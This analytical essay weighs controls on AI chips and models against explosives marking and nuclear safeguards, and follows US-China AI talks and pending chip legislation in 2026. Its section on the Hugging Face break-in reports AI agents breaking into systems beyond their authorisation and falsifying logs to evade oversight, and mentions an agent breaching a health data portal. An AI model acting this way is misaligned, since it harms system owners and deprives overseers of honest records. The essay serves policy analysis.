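On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia. Customers can then show American export officials which chips they have and where. The software works on three generations of chips, but it can confirm that a chip is genuine only on the newest two. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. The company gave no start date and did not explain exactly how auditors would check locations.

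The announcement weakened an argument the industry had made against legislation. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. But the company's decision to require its own tracking software makes his account easier to believe.

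A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet so that it never replies. Investigators would at least know from the missing reply which chip to look for, whereas an airport gets no warning when someone obtains unmarked Semtex.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at this practice. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

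### Marks on models, customer checks and audits

Identification taggants are comparable to marks that show which model produced a text or picture, or who trained a model. China has issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Like taggants, these marks would mainly help investigators after the event.

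Marks hidden in model weights would also be easier to remove. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that fine-tuning (further training by a later user) removes the controls built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform can survive. Hidden marks may well be just as vulnerable. People avoiding marks could also use an older published model that never had one, much as a bomber could use old untagged gunpowder.

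Checks on customers resemble the European rules on precursors, under which sellers verify some buyers and report suspicious orders. Cloud companies would find out who is renting large amounts of compute and why. There are far fewer large cloud companies than fertilizer dealers, and the cloud companies already keep detailed billing records. But a customer turned away by one company can split the work among several others. In 2023 the United States ordered cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, then revoked the order in January 2025.

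An audit system like ICAO's would examine governments, which would inspect developers. Auditors would check whether a government requires companies to report serious incidents, employs people who can test models, and has the legal power to order a company to fix a fault. Few governments could score well now. Even Britain's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers, not a statute, to evaluate models before their release.

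ICAO's record of postponed audits and unresolved faults suggests that expectations should be modest. Other governments can at least refuse flights from an airport with poor screening, but they would find it much harder to keep out a poorly tested model once its weights were on the internet.

### Which controls exist in 2026

In the hardware paper, published in April 2026, Ansari sorts 20 possible controls by how ready they are. These are the ratings for monitoring:

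| Control | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Misses privately owned chips and work split among companies |
| Software that recognizes AI training | Usable now if the cloud company cooperates | No systematic tests against customers who disguise their work |
| Measuring a site's power use | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
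| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can split work among companies or countries |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

Software that recognizes AI training has been right 95 per cent of the time in tests, but nobody was trying to hide the workloads tested.

Chip meters matter most for an agreement between rivals, because they could show how much computing a chip had done without anyone having to trust its owner. H100s already count operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips to be useful. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as the marking convention took to enter into force. Ansari fears that chip production may be spread across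 more companies by then.

The other controls most needed for a treaty are just as immature. They include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself.

Ansari's September paper rates 20 controls on the use of finished models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher checked seven, agreed exactly on five and was more cautious about the other two.

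The controls available now therefore suit a government supervising companies that broadly cooperate, but most of the controls it would need to check on a rival do not exist yet.

### How far the analogy holds

Chips share several features that helped plastic explosives get a binding rule. Few companies make them, they are expensive, and the rule could cover a narrow class of product. Their buyers are mostly companies that need licences, not millions of private owners like those who opposed taggants in gunpowder. But the chip industry can still lobby effectively. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led a successful effort in 2025 to remove a chip measure from the annual defence bill.

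The explosives record shows that a control can be useful even when some determined people get round it. Like the marking of explosives, location checks on AI chips could make evasion harder and riskier, even if they caught only some smugglers.

AI developers keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same chips, whereas plastic explosives do not become much more powerful each year. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research into better training methods, since otherwise models below the limit would keep improving. The marking convention, by contrast, exempts small quantities of unmarked explosive for research.

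A marker also doesn't limit how an owner uses the marked product. The marking agent in Semtex is useful at airports because no bag there should contain explosives. But a licensed company can train a dangerous model on registered chips at their registered address, and a location check would not detect it.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle. In 1991 no government's security depended on making undetectable explosives, and producer states accepted the same duty to mark theirs. American location checks are meant to keep advanced chips out of China, so China has no reason to support them. The report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. A treaty like the marking convention would need to offer something to both countries, and a tool for enforcing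 one side's embargo doesn't.

Governments would also want to be able to withdraw quickly from any limits on their own AI development. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice, partly because a company has built a very large AI data centre in about that time. By comparison, the Tokyo Convention requires six months' notice, though its duties hardly affect a state's security.

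### The comparison with uranium

Many proposals are modeled on nuclear controls instead. Ansari describes a proposal for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The nuclear comparison is better when the aim is to restrain governments. Nuclear inspectors can visit a country's plants and account for its material, whereas ICAO has no power to inspect explosives factories. Scher and colleagues would similarly begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Ansari adds that AI hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves signs that inspectors can find. This standard comes from nuclear verification, and engineers could probably meet it sooner than they could make hardware tamper-proof.

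Controls on uranium are a poor guide to controlling model weights. A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, but copying a model takes no such material and leaves the original intact. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because they make the dangerous product without becoming part of it. Chip controls would do little about a published model that runs on ordinary computers, just as centrifuge controls do little about enriched uranium that has already left the plant.

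The marking convention is a better guide to a smaller task, such as making smuggled chips easier to find, though its lack of inspections is a reason for caution even there.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents used OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

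Most input controls aim to keep materials from people who should not have them. They would have done little here because OpenAI was entitled to its chips and weights. The failure was more like Pan Am's handling of transferred bags before Lockerbie, when a licensed company ran its own operation badly and its regulator did not stop it. Outside audits and a duty to report incidents are more relevant to this kind of harm than marking or border checks.

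The first responses were domestic and mostly voluntary. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law, and the Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

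The United States and China had begun discussing AI before the break-in. After a summit in May, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments have an interest in this, as both blocs once had in stopping hijackers. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

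The United States and China left their channel for AI incidents largely undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not given a start date or specified which incidents would count or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

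On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Because the agreement concerns military decisions, it places no duty on companies that make chips or train models, even if both governments honour it.

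By early December 2026, less than five months after the break-in, no binding international rule had followed. The Council of Europe's earlier AI treaty, which the World Internet Conference describes as the first legally binding one, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States took far longer than five months to agree on the marking convention, but work on it was well under way within six months of Lockerbie, whereas the announced US–China talks carry no commitment to a treaty.

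Congress had moved further on chips, mainly because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, more than a year before the break-in. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over shipments to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls that case the decisive trigger.

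The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. This could be a location signal, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the customer's site would also qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner with more warning can move the evidence first. Rehman's argument is sound, and it applies equally to ICAO's audits, which states know about months ahead.

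Eastland reported that on 3 December the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three bills was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

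The Match Act would also put pressure on American allies. As introduced in April, it gave them 150 days to adopt similar restrictions or face American controls on their companies' products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The version in the defence package also starts with negotiations, then would require the administration to impose controls beyond American borders. If it passes, companies in the Netherlands and Japan could face binding limits on their sales to China even though their governments had not ratified a treaty.
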